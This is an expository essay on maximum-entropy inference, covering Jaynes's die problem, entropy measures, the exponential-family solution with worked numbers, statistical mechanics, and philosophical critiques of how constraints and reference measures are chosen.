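# Maximum-entropy inference and the meaning of the "least committed" distribution

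## The problem: choosing probabilities when the data do not fix them

Maximum-entropy inference is a method for choosing a probability distribution when the known facts are consistent with many. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed it in 1957, and physicists, statisticians and philosophers still disagree about what justifies it. In the usual illustration, a gambler knows only that a six-sided die has an expected score of 4.5. A fair die has an expected score of 3.5, so this one must favour the high faces in some way. How much probability should the gambler give to each face on the next throw?

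Jaynes posed this problem in lectures at Brandeis in 1962. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces his wording, in which someone has thrown the die N times and reports only that the average was 4.5. Moving from an average over past throws to an expectation for the next one needs a separate justification, so for now we assume the expectation itself is known.

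A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a nonnegative number, and these numbers sum to 1. For a fair die, each face has probability 1/6. The expectation of a quantity is its average over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected score of a fair die is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5. A constraint is a condition the chosen distribution must meet, usually that the expectation of some quantity has a stated value. Here the constraint is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅ + 6p₆ = 4.5, where pᵢ is the probability of face i. The feasible set is the set of all distributions that meet the constraints. It includes the distribution that gives probability 1/2 each to four and five, because (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5, but not the fair die, whose expected score is 3.5.

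The feasible set for this die is large. Here are four of its members:

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One or six | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Top four | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heavy six | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Any blend of these also has an expected score of 4.5. The six unknown probabilities have to satisfy only two equations, one for the total and one for the expected score, so four degrees of freedom remain. The probability of a six can be anything from 0 to 0.7. If a bookmaker offered a ticket that paid £100 if a six came up, the gambler could call any price from nothing to £70 fair without contradicting the known expected score.

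The same problem arises with quantities that vary continuously. Their probabilities are given by a density instead of a list. The density is a curve p(x), and the area under it over an interval is the probability that the quantity falls in that interval. If a length is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2 metres, its density is 0.5 throughout that range, and the probability that it falls between 0.5 and 1 metre is 0.25.

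The problem also arises in physics. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) gives the example of an impurity atom in a crystal that may occupy any of n sites along a line. X-ray experiments have shown a moderate preference for some sites, and the evidence is summarized by a single average. Over many earlier instances, cos(kx) averaged 0.3, where x is the atom's position and k is a constant. A physicist who wants a probability for each site faces the same problem as the gambler.

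Some knowledge is too vague to serve as a constraint. Jaynes required information to be testable, meaning that there is a procedure for determining whether a given distribution agrees with it. The statement "the probability that the parameter exceeds 10 is at least 90 per cent" is testable, but a report that a colleague seemed pleased by the idea of a high value is not, even if the colleague has good judgment.

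### Where the principle of indifference stops

The oldest rule for choosing probabilities without data is to treat the cases alike. Laplace's *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, reduced problems of chance to counting equally possible cases, meaning cases that we are "equally undecided about". The probability of an event is then the share of those cases in which it happens. John Maynard Keynes, who disliked the rule, named it the "principle of indifference" in 1921. His version assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to expect one rather than another.

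The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes an old objection that the principle of indifference is circular, because being equally undecided between the six faces of a die seems much the same as giving them equal probability. Keynes's version of the principle avoids this circularity only if people can recognise that evidence is balanced without already using probabilities to weigh it, which is doubtful outside artificial examples.

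Even if we accept the principle of indifference, it does not solve the die problem. With no information about the die, the principle gives each face a probability of 1/6, so the expected score is 3.5. The constraint that the expected score is 4.5 contradicts this and is a reason to favour the six over the one. The principle therefore no longer applies, and it includes no rule for how unequal the probabilities should be. Laplace wrote that if the cases are not equally possible, one must first determine their respective possibilities, and he counted this among the most delicate points in the theory of chance.

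The top-four distribution applies indifference only to the three, four, five and six, giving them equal probability. It has the right expected score, but it gives the one and the two zero probability, and an expected score of 4.5 is no evidence that the die cannot land on either.

A more sophisticated attempt is to be indifferent between whole distributions by spreading belief evenly over all the values that the six probabilities might have, then averaging. But what counts as "evenly" depends on the coordinates. *The Art of Probability Assignment* (Dimitrov, 2012) compares two ways of doing it for measurements that fall into n bins. If s of m measurements have fallen in a particular bin, spreading belief evenly over the probabilities gives that bin a probability of (s + 1)/(m + n). Spreading it evenly over their square roots, which are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, gives (s + ½)/(m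 + n/2). For a die that has come up six on its only throw, the formulas put the probability of another six at 0.29 and 0.375. After 600 throws with 200 sixes, they differ by less than 0.001. The choice of coordinates therefore matters mainly when data are scarce, which is also when people want a principle for choosing probabilities.

### Entropy, and how it reached Jaynes

Jaynes's way out was to compare the feasible distributions by a number. The Shannon entropy of a distribution p is

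H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

with the sum running over the outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally probable, so for a six-sided die it cannot exceed ln 6, or about 1.79. Among the distributions in the table, "one or six" has an entropy of 0.61, "four or five" 0.69, "top four" 1.39 and "heavy six" 1.50. The maximum-entropy rule is to take the feasible distribution with the largest entropy of all, which for this die climbs steadily from 0.05 on the one to 0.35 on the six.

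A companion quantity, relative entropy or Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far p lies from some other distribution m. It is the expectation under p of ln(p/m):

D(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ).

The relative entropy of "heavy six" from the fair die is 0.29. Swapping the two gives 0.24, so relative entropy is not an ordinary distance, though it is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are the same. If m is 1/6 on every face, D(p‖m) equals ln 6 − H(p), so the feasible distribution with the largest entropy also has the smallest relative entropy from the fair die. In general, m is the reference measure, the weighting of the possibilities against which one measures entropy, and the analyst has to supply it.

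The formula for entropy is older than Shannon. In his nineteenth-century work on gases, Ludwig Boltzmann took the probability of a macroscopic state to be proportional to the volume of microscopic arrangements compatible with it. Equilibrium was the state with the largest volume, and entropy was, up to a constant, the logarithm of that volume. Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, trace the link between entropy and "missing information" to an observation Boltzmann made in 1894.

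The American physicist Willard Gibbs, whose treatise *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics* (1902) gave the subject its modern form, faced a physical version of the die problem. According to the statistician Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, a distribution spread evenly over the states with exactly the right energy is awkward to calculate with, so Gibbs fixed only the expected energy. Many distributions have the same expected energy. By analogy with Boltzmann's equilibrium, he chose the one that maximises −∫ p ln p dx.

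Claude Shannon arrived at the same expression in 1948 while studying communication, where it measures uncertainty about a message. Relative entropy has a separate history. According to the encyclopedia article *Information Theory*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good used it in wartime code-breaking, and Solomon Kullback, another code-breaker, worked out its properties systematically in a 1959 book.

Jaynes was a graduate student in statistical mechanics when he found Shannon's work in the Princeton library. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, quotes him ranking it above anything a scientist had done since the Dirac equation. Shannon, however, urged moderation in applying information theory to other fields in a short 1956 piece, "The Bandwagon", published the year before Jaynes applied it to physics.

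### What Jaynes claimed

Jaynes argued in 1957 that Gibbs's recipe is a general rule of inference rather than a rule about gases. He described the distribution it selects as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", and added that the results would be the best estimates possible on the information available whether or not they agreed with experiment. For the die, his claim concerns what someone who knows only that the average is 4.5 ought to believe. It does not predict how the die will land, since the die may be weighted so that only fours and fives ever come up.

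*Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson, 2024) states Jaynes's claim in almost the same words he used in 1957. But the claim conflates an aim with a measure. The aim is to choose the least committed distribution from the feasible set, and the measure is Shannon entropy, which that distribution is supposed to maximize. Someone can accept the aim and reject the measure. Jaynes's 1968 wording is compatible with this, since he called the distribution spread out as uniformly as possible only "in a certain sense", and wrote that it serves its intuitive purpose "in at least one sense".

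Jaynes held that two people with the same prior information should assign the same probabilities, because otherwise the analysis depends on who performs it. This demand for consistency is a good reason to want a rule that picks out a single distribution, but it does not favor the least committed one. Any fixed rule would satisfy it, even an arbitrary one such as always choosing the feasible distribution with the most probability on a six. The case for the least committed distribution needs a further premise, that a person should not believe more than the information warrants.

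Some people reject the aim. Jaynes's opponents in L. J. Savage's "personalistic" school let people with the same information hold different priors, the distributions they hold before seeing the data. Others represent opinion by a set of distributions, so the gambler could keep the whole feasible set without choosing one distribution from it. Shalizi objects to an earlier step, the constraint itself, because he sees no basis in logic or probability theory for making expectations match observed values.

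Dimitrov is a more useful critic for separating the two parts because he accepts the aim, which he finds "very difficult for a rational person to argue with". He disputes that Shannon entropy identifies the least committed distribution.

One of Dimitrov's objections is that Shannon's entropy belongs to a larger family, the Rényi entropies, which he considers equally reasonable. The Rényi entropy of order 2, for example, is −ln Σ pᵢ². It scores "top four" at 1.39 and "heavy six" at 1.20, the reverse of their Shannon ranking. Maximising it over the whole feasible set gives the six a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for Shannon's entropy. The choice of measure therefore changes the answer, but Dimitrov does not argue that the alternatives are equally reasonable. Shannon's entropy has properties that the others lack, and the strength of his objection depends on how good the case is for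 giving them up.

Dimitrov's other objection concerns the difference between assigning probabilities where there were none and updating an existing distribution in light of new information. In his view, the maximum-entropy rule failed at assigning, and its users came to treat it as a rule for updating, which requires a starting distribution and so brings back the original problem. This is easy to miss with a die, because its six similar faces suggest a uniform starting distribution, but a continuous quantity has no such obvious starting point. Dimitrov proposes instead minimising the Fisher functional, which is small when a density has no steep slopes.

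The choice between the measures depends on what "least committed" means, and the phrase has at least five precise meanings. The first three below are the usual reasons for maximising entropy, and Dimitrov appeals to the other two.

- The distribution carries the least information, so that choosing any other would amount to claiming knowledge that nobody has.
- It can arise in the most ways, if one counts the long sequences of throws whose frequencies match it.
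- It is the safest choice in the worst case, because it keeps the largest loss that its user could expect under any feasible distribution as small as possible; Doyle (1982), in *Why maximize entropy?*, calls it "the least despised distribution in the world".
- It is the least sensitive to disturbance, such as a slight blurring of the variable or a change in the prior behind it.
- It makes estimation hardest, in that even the most efficient estimator of the density's position performs as badly as the constraints permit.

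## Jaynes's rule and how to calculate with it

The maximum-entropy rule picks one member of the feasible set, and the solution always has the same form. To see why with the die, suppose we start with a feasible distribution that gives every face some probability. We then move a small probability ε from face 1 and another ε from face 3 to face 2. The probabilities still sum to 1, and the expected score is still 4.5, because it changes by ε(−1 − 3 + 2 × 2) = 0.

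For small ε, this transfer changes the entropy by ε ln(p₁p₃/p₂²). If p₁p₃ is larger than p₂², the transfer raises the entropy, and if p₁p₃ is smaller, the opposite transfer raises it. At the maximum, neither transfer can raise the entropy, so p₁p₃ = p₂², or equivalently p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂. The same holds for any three neighbouring faces, so the probabilities change by the same factor from each face to the next, and only that factor remains to be calculated.

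### The exponential form

In the general problem the outcomes are x₁ to xₙ, and the expectation of some quantity f must equal F. For the die, f is the score and F is 4.5. Lagrange's method for maximising under constraints is to subtract a multiple of each constraint from the entropy, with multipliers α and λ whose values are still unknown:

L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) − λ(Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) − F).

Both brackets are zero on the feasible set, so L equals the entropy there. At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

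−ln pᵢ − 1 − α − λf(xᵢ) = 0.

Hence pᵢ is exp(−1 − α) times exp(−λf(xᵢ)). The factor exp(−1 − α) is the same for every outcome, and because the probabilities sum to 1, it must equal 1/Z, where

Z(λ) = Σ exp(−λf(xᵢ)), so that pᵢ = exp(−λf(xᵢ))/Z(λ).

Z is the partition function, a name that comes from physics. The constraint on f then fixes λ. Differentiating ln Z gives minus the expectation of f, so the equation to solve is

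−d ln Z/dλ = F.

Jaynes writes the exponent with a plus sign, which reverses the sign of λ but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Differentiating ln Z a second time gives the variance of f. The variance is positive unless f is the same for every outcome, so the expectation of f falls as λ rises, and at most one λ can satisfy the equation. When λ is zero, all outcomes are equally probable. Outcomes with a smaller f are more probable when λ is positive and less probable when it is negative.

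As λ varies, this formula produces an exponential family of distributions. Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, traces such families to the work of Boltzmann and Gibbs between 1870 and 1900. Statisticians arrived at them in the 1930s because, in these families, a summary of fixed size can preserve all of a sample's information about the parameters, however large the sample.

### Why the solution is the maximum

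Lagrange's condition finds points where the entropy is stationary, and it assumes that every outcome has a positive probability. A full proof must also cover feasible distributions such as "four or five", which gives the other four faces zero probability. Strimmer gives a short proof that needs no multipliers.

The proof uses log loss, the penalty −ln p(x) for having given probability p(x) to the outcome x that occurred. Let p* be the exponential solution and q any feasible distribution. The log loss of p* at the outcome x is λf(x) + ln Z. Its expectation under q therefore depends on q only through the expectation of f, which is F for every feasible distribution, including p* itself. So

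−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ* = λF + ln Z = H(p*).

Subtracting H(q) from both sides gives

H(p*) − H(q) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ*) = D(q‖p*).

The last step is to show that relative entropy is never negative. For every positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = pᵢ*/qᵢ, multiplying by qᵢ and summing over the outcomes with qᵢ > 0 gives −D(q‖p*) ≤ Σ(pᵢ* − qᵢ), and this sum cannot exceed zero. Every feasible distribution other than p* therefore has lower entropy than p*, and the difference equals its relative entropy from p*.

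The proof works only for feasible distributions. The fair die has more entropy than p*, but its expected score is 3.5, so it is not feasible and its expected log loss under p* is not H(p*).

The identity also provides a shortcut. *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution* proves that a density of exponential form that meets the constraints must be the maximum-entropy one. An analyst can therefore write down the form, look for a λ that satisfies the constraints, and stop once they find one.

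### The die with an expected score of 4.5

Write r for exp(−λ), the factor by which the probability changes from one face to the next. The expected score is then

(r + 2r² + 3r³ + 4r⁴ + 5r⁵ + 6r⁶)/(r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵ + r⁶).

Setting this equal to 4.5 and clearing the fraction gives

3r⁵ + r⁴ − r³ − 3r² − 5r − 7 = 0.

The coefficients change sign only once, so the equation has one positive root, which is quick to find by trial and error. A factor of 1.4 gives an expected score of 4.42, and a factor of 1.5 gives 4.58. The root is 1.4493, so λ is −0.371 and Z is 26.66.

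| Face | rⁱ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.449 | 0.0544 |
| 2 | 2.100 | 0.0788 |
| 3 | 3.044 | 0.1142 |
| 4 | 4.411 | 0.1654 |
| 5 | 6.393 | 0.2398 |
| 6 | 9.265 | 0.3475 |

A gambler who adopts these probabilities would price the £100 ticket on a six at £34.75, whereas the constraint alone allowed any price up to £70. The entropy is λF + ln Z, or 1.614 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with 1.792 for a fair die.

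The feasible distribution "heavy six" has an entropy of 1.498, which is 0.116 below the maximum. Computing D(q‖p*) face by face also gives 0.116. The relative entropy of "heavy six" from the fair die is 0.294, the sum of 0.116 and the relative entropy of p* from the fair die, 0.178. This is an instance of the Pythagorean identity, which holds with any member of the exponential family in place of the fair die.

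Bec, Le Corre and Garivier (2026), in *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction*, draw a practical consequence from it. Suppose the die's true distribution is "heavy six", and the gambler has to approximate it by a member of the exponential family, measuring error by the relative entropy from the truth to the approximation. The best choice is the member whose expected score is 4.5, which the gambler can find without knowing more about the true distribution than its expected score.

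Bec and colleagues then ask whether a measure other than relative entropy would also work. They consider the f-divergences, a large class of measures that average a convex function of the ratio between two distributions, and use the same measure to select the distribution and to score the approximation. Relative entropy is the only smooth f-divergence for which matching the known expectations always gives the best approximation. This is a good reason to use relative entropy to approximate an unknown distribution. It does not show that the selected distribution is the least committed one, because someone can approximate well and still believe more than the evidence warrants.

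### How much the solution predicts

The die's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 under the maximum-entropy distribution, so the distribution is of little help in predicting a single throw. Jaynes makes the same point with his impurity atom, for which f is cos(kx) and F is 0.3. With many sites along the line, the probability of a site is proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kx)), so a site where the cosine is 1 is about 3.5 times as probable as one where it is −1.

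Jaynes uses this distribution to estimate sin²(kx), which determines how likely the atom is to reflect a neutron. The expected value is 0.48, close to the 0.50 that a uniform distribution would give, and the standard deviation is 0.35. If the average cosine had been 0.95, the estimate would have been 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The rule therefore gives reliable predictions only for quantities whose resulting distribution is sharply peaked. The same distribution also gives the standard deviation, which measures how unreliable each estimate is.

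### Several constraints, and bounds

When several expectations are known, each has its own multiplier, and the solution is proportional to exp(−λ₁f₁(x) − … − λₘfₘ(x)). Setting −∂ ln Z/∂λₖ equal to Fₖ for each k gives m equations for the m multipliers.

An extra constraint that agrees with the existing solution makes no difference. The die's maximum-entropy distribution implies an expected squared score of 22.55. If a gambler learns this figure and adds it as a constraint, its multiplier is zero and the probabilities stay the same. Any other attainable figure would change the distribution and lower its entropy. Contradictory constraints, such as an expected score of 4.5 and an expected doubled score of 10, leave the equations without a solution. Jaynes thinks the method should fail in that case, and he is surely right, because no distribution satisfies both constraints.

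If the gambler enters the same fact twice, as an expected score of 4.5 and an expected doubled score of 9, many pairs of multipliers work, and they all give the same probabilities. *Tensor network representations of discrete maximum entropy distributions via mean polytopes* (2026) states this in general for discrete outcomes, and also that an exponential solution exists exactly when the required expectations lie inside the attainable range, not on its edge. A die can have any expected score from 1 to 6, and every value strictly between 1 and 6 has an exponential solution. If the expected score is exactly 6, the only feasible distribution makes a six certain. That distribution trivially has the largest entropy, but no finite λ produces it, because the exponential formula gives every face a positive probability.

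The known facts may also be bounds. In *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution*, a bound has a multiplier of zero if the solution satisfies it without reaching it. A gambler who knows only that the expected score is at most 4.5 should therefore treat the die as fair, since a fair die's expected score is 3.5. If the gambler knows only that it is at least 4.5, the answer is the distribution in the table, because the maximum entropy falls as the expected score rises above 3.5.

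### Continuous quantities

For a density, integrals replace the sums, and the entropy is −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx. Unlike the entropy of a die, this entropy can be negative. It also depends on the coordinate used to describe the quantity, so the results here assume that x is the right coordinate. The identity H(p*) − H(q) = D(q‖p*) still holds if a solution exists and the entropies are finite. *On entropy, entropy-like quantities, and applications* (Amigó, Keller and Unakafova, 2022) collects the standard cases.

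If we know only that x lies between a and b, the exponent has no f terms, so the density is constant at 1/(b − a). Its entropy is ln(b − a), which is 0.69 for a length between 0 and 2 metres.

If x can be any positive number and its expectation is m, the partition function is the integral of exp(−λx) from zero to infinity, which is 1/λ for positive λ. Then −d ln Z/dλ is also 1/λ, so λ = 1/m and

p(x) = (1/m) exp(−x/m).

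This is the exponential distribution, with an entropy of 1 + ln m. Someone who knows only that the expected wait for a bus is 10 minutes would assign a probability of exp(−3), or about 0.05, to waiting more than half an hour. A uniform density between 0 and 20 minutes has the same expectation but gives such a wait zero probability. Its entropy is 3.00, compared with 3.30 for the exponential.

If x ranges over the whole line with expectation μ and variance σ², we can take f to be (x − μ)². The partition function is √(π/λ), and the equation for λ gives λ = 1/(2σ²). The density is then proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)), which is the normal distribution. Its entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²), or 1.42 when the variance is 1, while a uniform density with the same variance has an entropy of 1.24. If we fix only the variance, the rule determines the density's shape but not its position, because sliding the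 normal density along the line changes neither its variance nor its entropy.

### When no distribution has the largest entropy

Some constraints have no maximum-entropy solution even though many densities satisfy them. The simplest case fixes only the mean of a variable that can take any real value. The solution would have to be proportional to exp(−λx), but the area under this curve is infinite for every λ. The curve grows without limit to the left if λ is positive, grows without limit to the right if λ is negative, and is flat if λ is zero.

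The entropies show the same failure, because they have no upper limit. Normal densities with expectation zero and standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100 have entropies of 1.42, 3.72 and 6.02, and each further tenfold increase in standard deviation adds 2.30. All of these densities are feasible, so any proposed density has less entropy than some other feasible one. To get an answer, an analyst must add a constraint, such as a variance or a finite range, and the rule does not determine which.

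The entropy can also have an upper limit that no feasible density reaches. Amigó and colleagues give the example of fixing the expectations of x, x² and x³ on the whole line. One such case requires an expectation of 0, a variance of 1 and an expected cube of 1. The normal density has the largest entropy for that expectation and variance, but its expected cube is 0 because it is symmetrical. Moving a probability of one in a billion to a point near x = 1,000 adds about 1 to the expected cube but only 0.001 to the expected square, and a small adjustment elsewhere restores the variance. If the moved probability is spread over a short interval, the distribution still has a density and the entropy hardly changes. Moving less probability further out brings the entropy as close as one likes to that of the normal density, but never equal to it.

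Mathematicians have long known that such failures occur with several constraints. It is less well known that they can occur with only one, as *Maximizing Entropy with an Expectation Constraint and One-Parameter Exponential Families of Distributions* (Neuhoff, 2024) points out. For example, let f(x) = ln x + 3 ln ln x for x ≥ e. When λ is 1, the exponential form is proportional to 1/(x(ln x)³), the area under the curve is finite, and the expectation of f is 3.5. When λ is below 1, the area is infinite, and when λ is above 1, the expectation is smaller than 3.5. Therefore no λ gives an expectation of 4, although many other densities do. The entropies of those densities can be arbitrarily close to 4 − ln 2, or about 3.31, but none attains it.

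### The Boltzmann distribution

The same calculation gives the central formula of statistical mechanics, which derives the properties of matter in bulk from its microscopic states. Suppose a physicist knows only the expected energy U of a system that exchanges energy with its surroundings and can be in states with energies E₁, E₂ and so on. With energy in place of the die's score, the solution is pᵢ = exp(−λEᵢ)/Z. This is the Boltzmann distribution, which Gibbs called the canonical ensemble. The maximum entropy is λU + ln Z, which changes with U at the rate λ. In thermodynamics, entropy changes with energy at the rate 1/T, where T is the absolute temperature, and thermodynamic entropy is Shannon's multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k. Hence λ = 1/(kT). At room temperature, kT is about 0.025 electronvolts, so a state with 0.1 electronvolts more energy than another is only about 2 per cent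 as probable.

Jaynes took this to show that statistical mechanics is a form of inference. Physics supplies the states and their energies, and maximising entropy then gives the probabilities, without assuming that a gas passes through all its possible states over time. In his view, the predictions are accurate because the number of states is so enormous that the quantities of interest typically have a relative spread of about 10⁻¹². But the formula also has a physical derivation, which *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* contrasts with his. When a small system exchanges energy with a large environment, the probability of each of its states is proportional to the number of states left open to the environment, and the logarithm of that number falls almost linearly with the energy the small system takes. The formula's success therefore cannot establish that Jaynes's reading is right. Jaynes also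 drew support from its failures. By 1900, Gibbs's method was giving wrong heat capacities, and real systems had less entropy than it predicted. The missing fact was that energies come in discrete levels. Jaynes described this as an additional constraint and concluded that the rule is most useful when its predictions fail. However, discreteness changed the list of possible states, which physicists have to settle before they can calculate an entropy, rather than adding another known average.

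## What must be supplied first: observables and a reference measure

The die calculation relied on two inputs. The gambler already knew that the expected score was 4.5, and the outcomes were the six faces, each counted once. The maximum-entropy rule supplies neither input, and changing either can substantially alter the answer.

### From an average to an expectation

*Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) describes how people commonly use the maximum-entropy rule. An analyst takes the average of some quantity over a sample, treats it as an expectation, and uses the resulting distribution to predict new data. But the average summarizes observations already made, and it can differ from the expectation, which is a property of the distribution for the next observation. A fair die, for example, sometimes averages 4.5 over ten throws, even though its expected score is 3.5.

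Jaynes treated an observed average as an expectation in his impurity atom example, where an average of 0.3 over earlier instances became the expected cosine. He counted such averages as testable information, but an average of 4.5 over ten throws is consistent with a fair die unless one has already decided that expectations must equal averages. When he discussed repeated experiments, he assumed that the results of the whole run would agree with the stated mean, since otherwise the information was false. That assumption is sound for very long runs, in which the average is almost certainly close to the expectation, but not for ten throws. At other times he did not mind where a constraint came from, and Dimitrov quotes him as allowing that it might be "only the guess of an idiot". This position is consistent, because one can apply the maximum-entropy rule to a constraint whoever proposed it,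 but it gives no reason for choosing the observed average as the constraint.

Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, found Jaynes's justification unsatisfactory and pointed out that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. For example, suppose 36 throws of a die have averaged 4.5. The usual rule sets the expected score at exactly 4.5 and gives a six a probability of 0.35. A more cautious analyst might allow for sampling error and require only that the expected score lie within two standard errors of the average, which here means between 4 and 5. Entropy falls as the expected score rises above 3.5, so the maximum is now at 4 and the probability of a six is 0.25, even though both analysts have the same data and maximise the same entropy.

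The usual rule does worst with small samples. In *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, Porta Mana (2009) tried it on dice thrown once, six times, twelve times and very many times, and distinguished the throws that were averaged from a new throw. If the average of a single throw is five, that throw must have been a five, yet the maximum-entropy distribution gives a five a probability of only 0.25. If the single throw was a six, the distribution also makes a six certain on the next throw. A single throw cannot average 3.5, but given that average, the rule still gives each face a probability of 1/6.

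For twelve throws averaging five, Porta Mana still found the prediction for a new throw too concentrated on five and six, which together receive a probability of 0.73. He found the results reasonable for very large samples. He admits that some of these judgments are matters of taste, and they depend on his belief that a heavily biased die is hard to make. The single six is a clearer case, because almost nobody would bet everything on a second six after seeing one.

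### Dimitrov's single measurements

Dimitrov starts with measurement. An instrument has limited precision, so a reading only places a value in one of many small intervals. Repeated readings form a histogram. He regards the frequencies in this histogram as knowledge, and probabilities as beliefs that people infer from those frequencies using a prior. These beliefs are useful for predicting later readings.

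Dimitrov takes the prediction to be the expectation because, among averages that transform the values by some function, take the weighted mean, and transform back, only the ordinary mean gives equivalent predictions under every change of unit and zero point. The geometric mean, for example, uses logarithms. If temperatures of 10 °C and 20 °C are equally probable, it predicts 14.1 °C, but the same calculation in Fahrenheit predicts 58.3 °F, which is 14.6 °C. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the median also gives equivalent predictions and is excluded only by Dimitrov's choice of this family.

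For consistency, a distribution used to predict future measurements should also "predict" the ones already made. So if a measurement of an observable gave the value a, the constraint is that the observable's expectation must be a. Dimitrov stresses that a is the result of a single measurement. If there were ten, he argues, using only their average would violate the principle of using all the available information, because the readings also show how widely the values spread.

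The choice of observables can greatly change the result. Suppose a passenger times ten buses and waits 9 minutes three times, 10 minutes four times and 11 minutes three times. The average wait is 10 minutes, and the maximum-entropy density for a positive quantity with that mean is exponential. It assigns a probability of only 0.07 to a wait between 9 and 11 minutes, the range that contains all ten waits. If the passenger also fixes the variance at the sample value of 0.67, the density becomes very nearly normal and the probability rises to 0.78.

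The objection to the average is therefore right, but Dimitrov's replacement does not avoid the trouble with small samples. A single throw of six would require an expected score of 6, which again makes another six certain. The passenger's remedy also has no natural stopping point, because ten throws of a die also yield the average square, the average cube and so on. The averages of the first five powers, together with the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, fix all six probabilities at the sample frequencies, so maximizing entropy has no effect. A face that has not yet come up then gets a probability of zero.

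In *Entropic Inference* (2012), a physicist's defence of the method, Caticha concludes that data alone supply no constraint. The average of any function of the data can be calculated, but the data don't show which function's average should be the constraint. Caticha therefore requires separate knowledge that a particular quantity f is relevant to the problem. For a gas in thermal equilibrium, physics shows that the relevant quantity is energy, although physicists hardly ever know its expected value. They leave that value unspecified, derive the family of Boltzmann distributions, and measure the temperature to select the right one.

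### A defence from repeated experiments

In *Consistent inference of probabilities for reproducible experiments*, Tikochinsky, Tishby and Levine (1984) restricted the method to repeatable experiments. They stated the consistency conditions that any algorithm for inferring a discrete distribution from given averages must satisfy, and found that only entropy maximisation satisfies them. The main idea is that the probabilities should not depend on how many repetitions the experimenter has in mind.

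Two throws of the die show how demanding this is. A gambler can apply an algorithm to one throw and multiply the probabilities, or apply it directly to the 36 ordered pairs with an expected total of 9. Maximum entropy gives a double six a probability of 0.121 either way, because exp(−6λ) times exp(−6λ) is exp(−12λ). Maximising the Rényi entropy of order 2 gives 0.096 by the first method and 0.083 by the second.

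This is a good argument for Shannon's entropy over its rivals once the expectations are given. It does not explain how to get them from data, because the derivation assumes that experimenters estimate expectations from sample averages. The argument can also mislead because its result does not depend on the number of repetitions. A fixed expectation implies the same probabilities for one throw as for a thousand, but one throw is much weaker evidence of the expectation's value.

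Caticha shows how to take account of the size of the sample when f is known to be relevant. The distribution for each throw is exp(−λf)/Z with λ unknown, and the analyst gives λ a prior density w(λ). After n throws in which f averaged f̄, Bayes's theorem makes the logarithm of the density for λ equal to ln w(λ) − n ln Z − nλf̄, plus a constant. Setting its derivative to zero gives the expectation at the most probable λ:

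F = f̄ − (1/n) d ln w/dλ.

The correction shrinks as n grows. If w is a normal density with standard deviation 1, centred on λ = 0 (the value for a fair die), a single throw of six gives an expected score of 5.2 instead of 6. A hundred throws averaging 4.5 give 4.496. The usual constraint rule is therefore a good approximation for large samples, but treating small samples correctly requires a prior for λ, the kind of choice the maximum-entropy rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

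In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Cheeseman and Stutz represent uncertainty about an expectation with a density instead of choosing a single value, and carry that density through the maximum-entropy formula. If the expected score of a three-sided die lies between 2.4 and 2.6, the probability of a three lies between 0.55 and 0.68. Jaynes had suggested adding the uncertainty as a further constraint on the variance, but they reply that such a constraint would concern the value of the expectation, not the outcomes of the throw. Their method represents the analyst's knowledge more faithfully, but it makes little difference to someone placing a single bet, who needs only the average probability, about 0.62.

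### Splitting an outcome in two

Now suppose the expected score really is 4.5. A second gambler knows the same things about the die's bias as the first, but records whether a six lands with its rows of spots pointing roughly north–south or east–west. This gambler therefore lists seven outcomes instead of six, and two of them score 6. Each extra point of score still multiplies an outcome's probability by a constant factor, but the factor that gives an expectation of 4.5 is now 1.236 instead of 1.449. The two kinds of six together have a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.35 before, so the £100 ticket is worth about £42 instead of £34.75.

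To restore the original answer, we can give each kind of six half the weight of an ordinary face and maximise −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ is the weight of outcome i. Grünwald (2013) proves in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* that changing the partition, the way one divides the possibilities into outcomes, is equivalent to changing the reference measure. In his example, an agent who distinguishes three outcomes gives the first a probability of 1/3, while one who cannot tell the other two apart gives it 1/2. Assigning the merged outcome a weight of 2 restores the 1/3. This dependence on the partition is a difficulty when nothing picks out a natural list of outcomes. Grünwald does not regard it as a difficulty for a die, since the symmetry of the cube is a good reason to count each face once.

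Many everyday questions are of this kind. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, ask for the probability that an unknown object is colourful. If the only distinction is between colourful and not colourful, maximum entropy gives 1/2. If "colourful" means red, blue or green, and an object may have any combination of these colours, seven of the eight combinations count as colourful, so the answer is 7/8.

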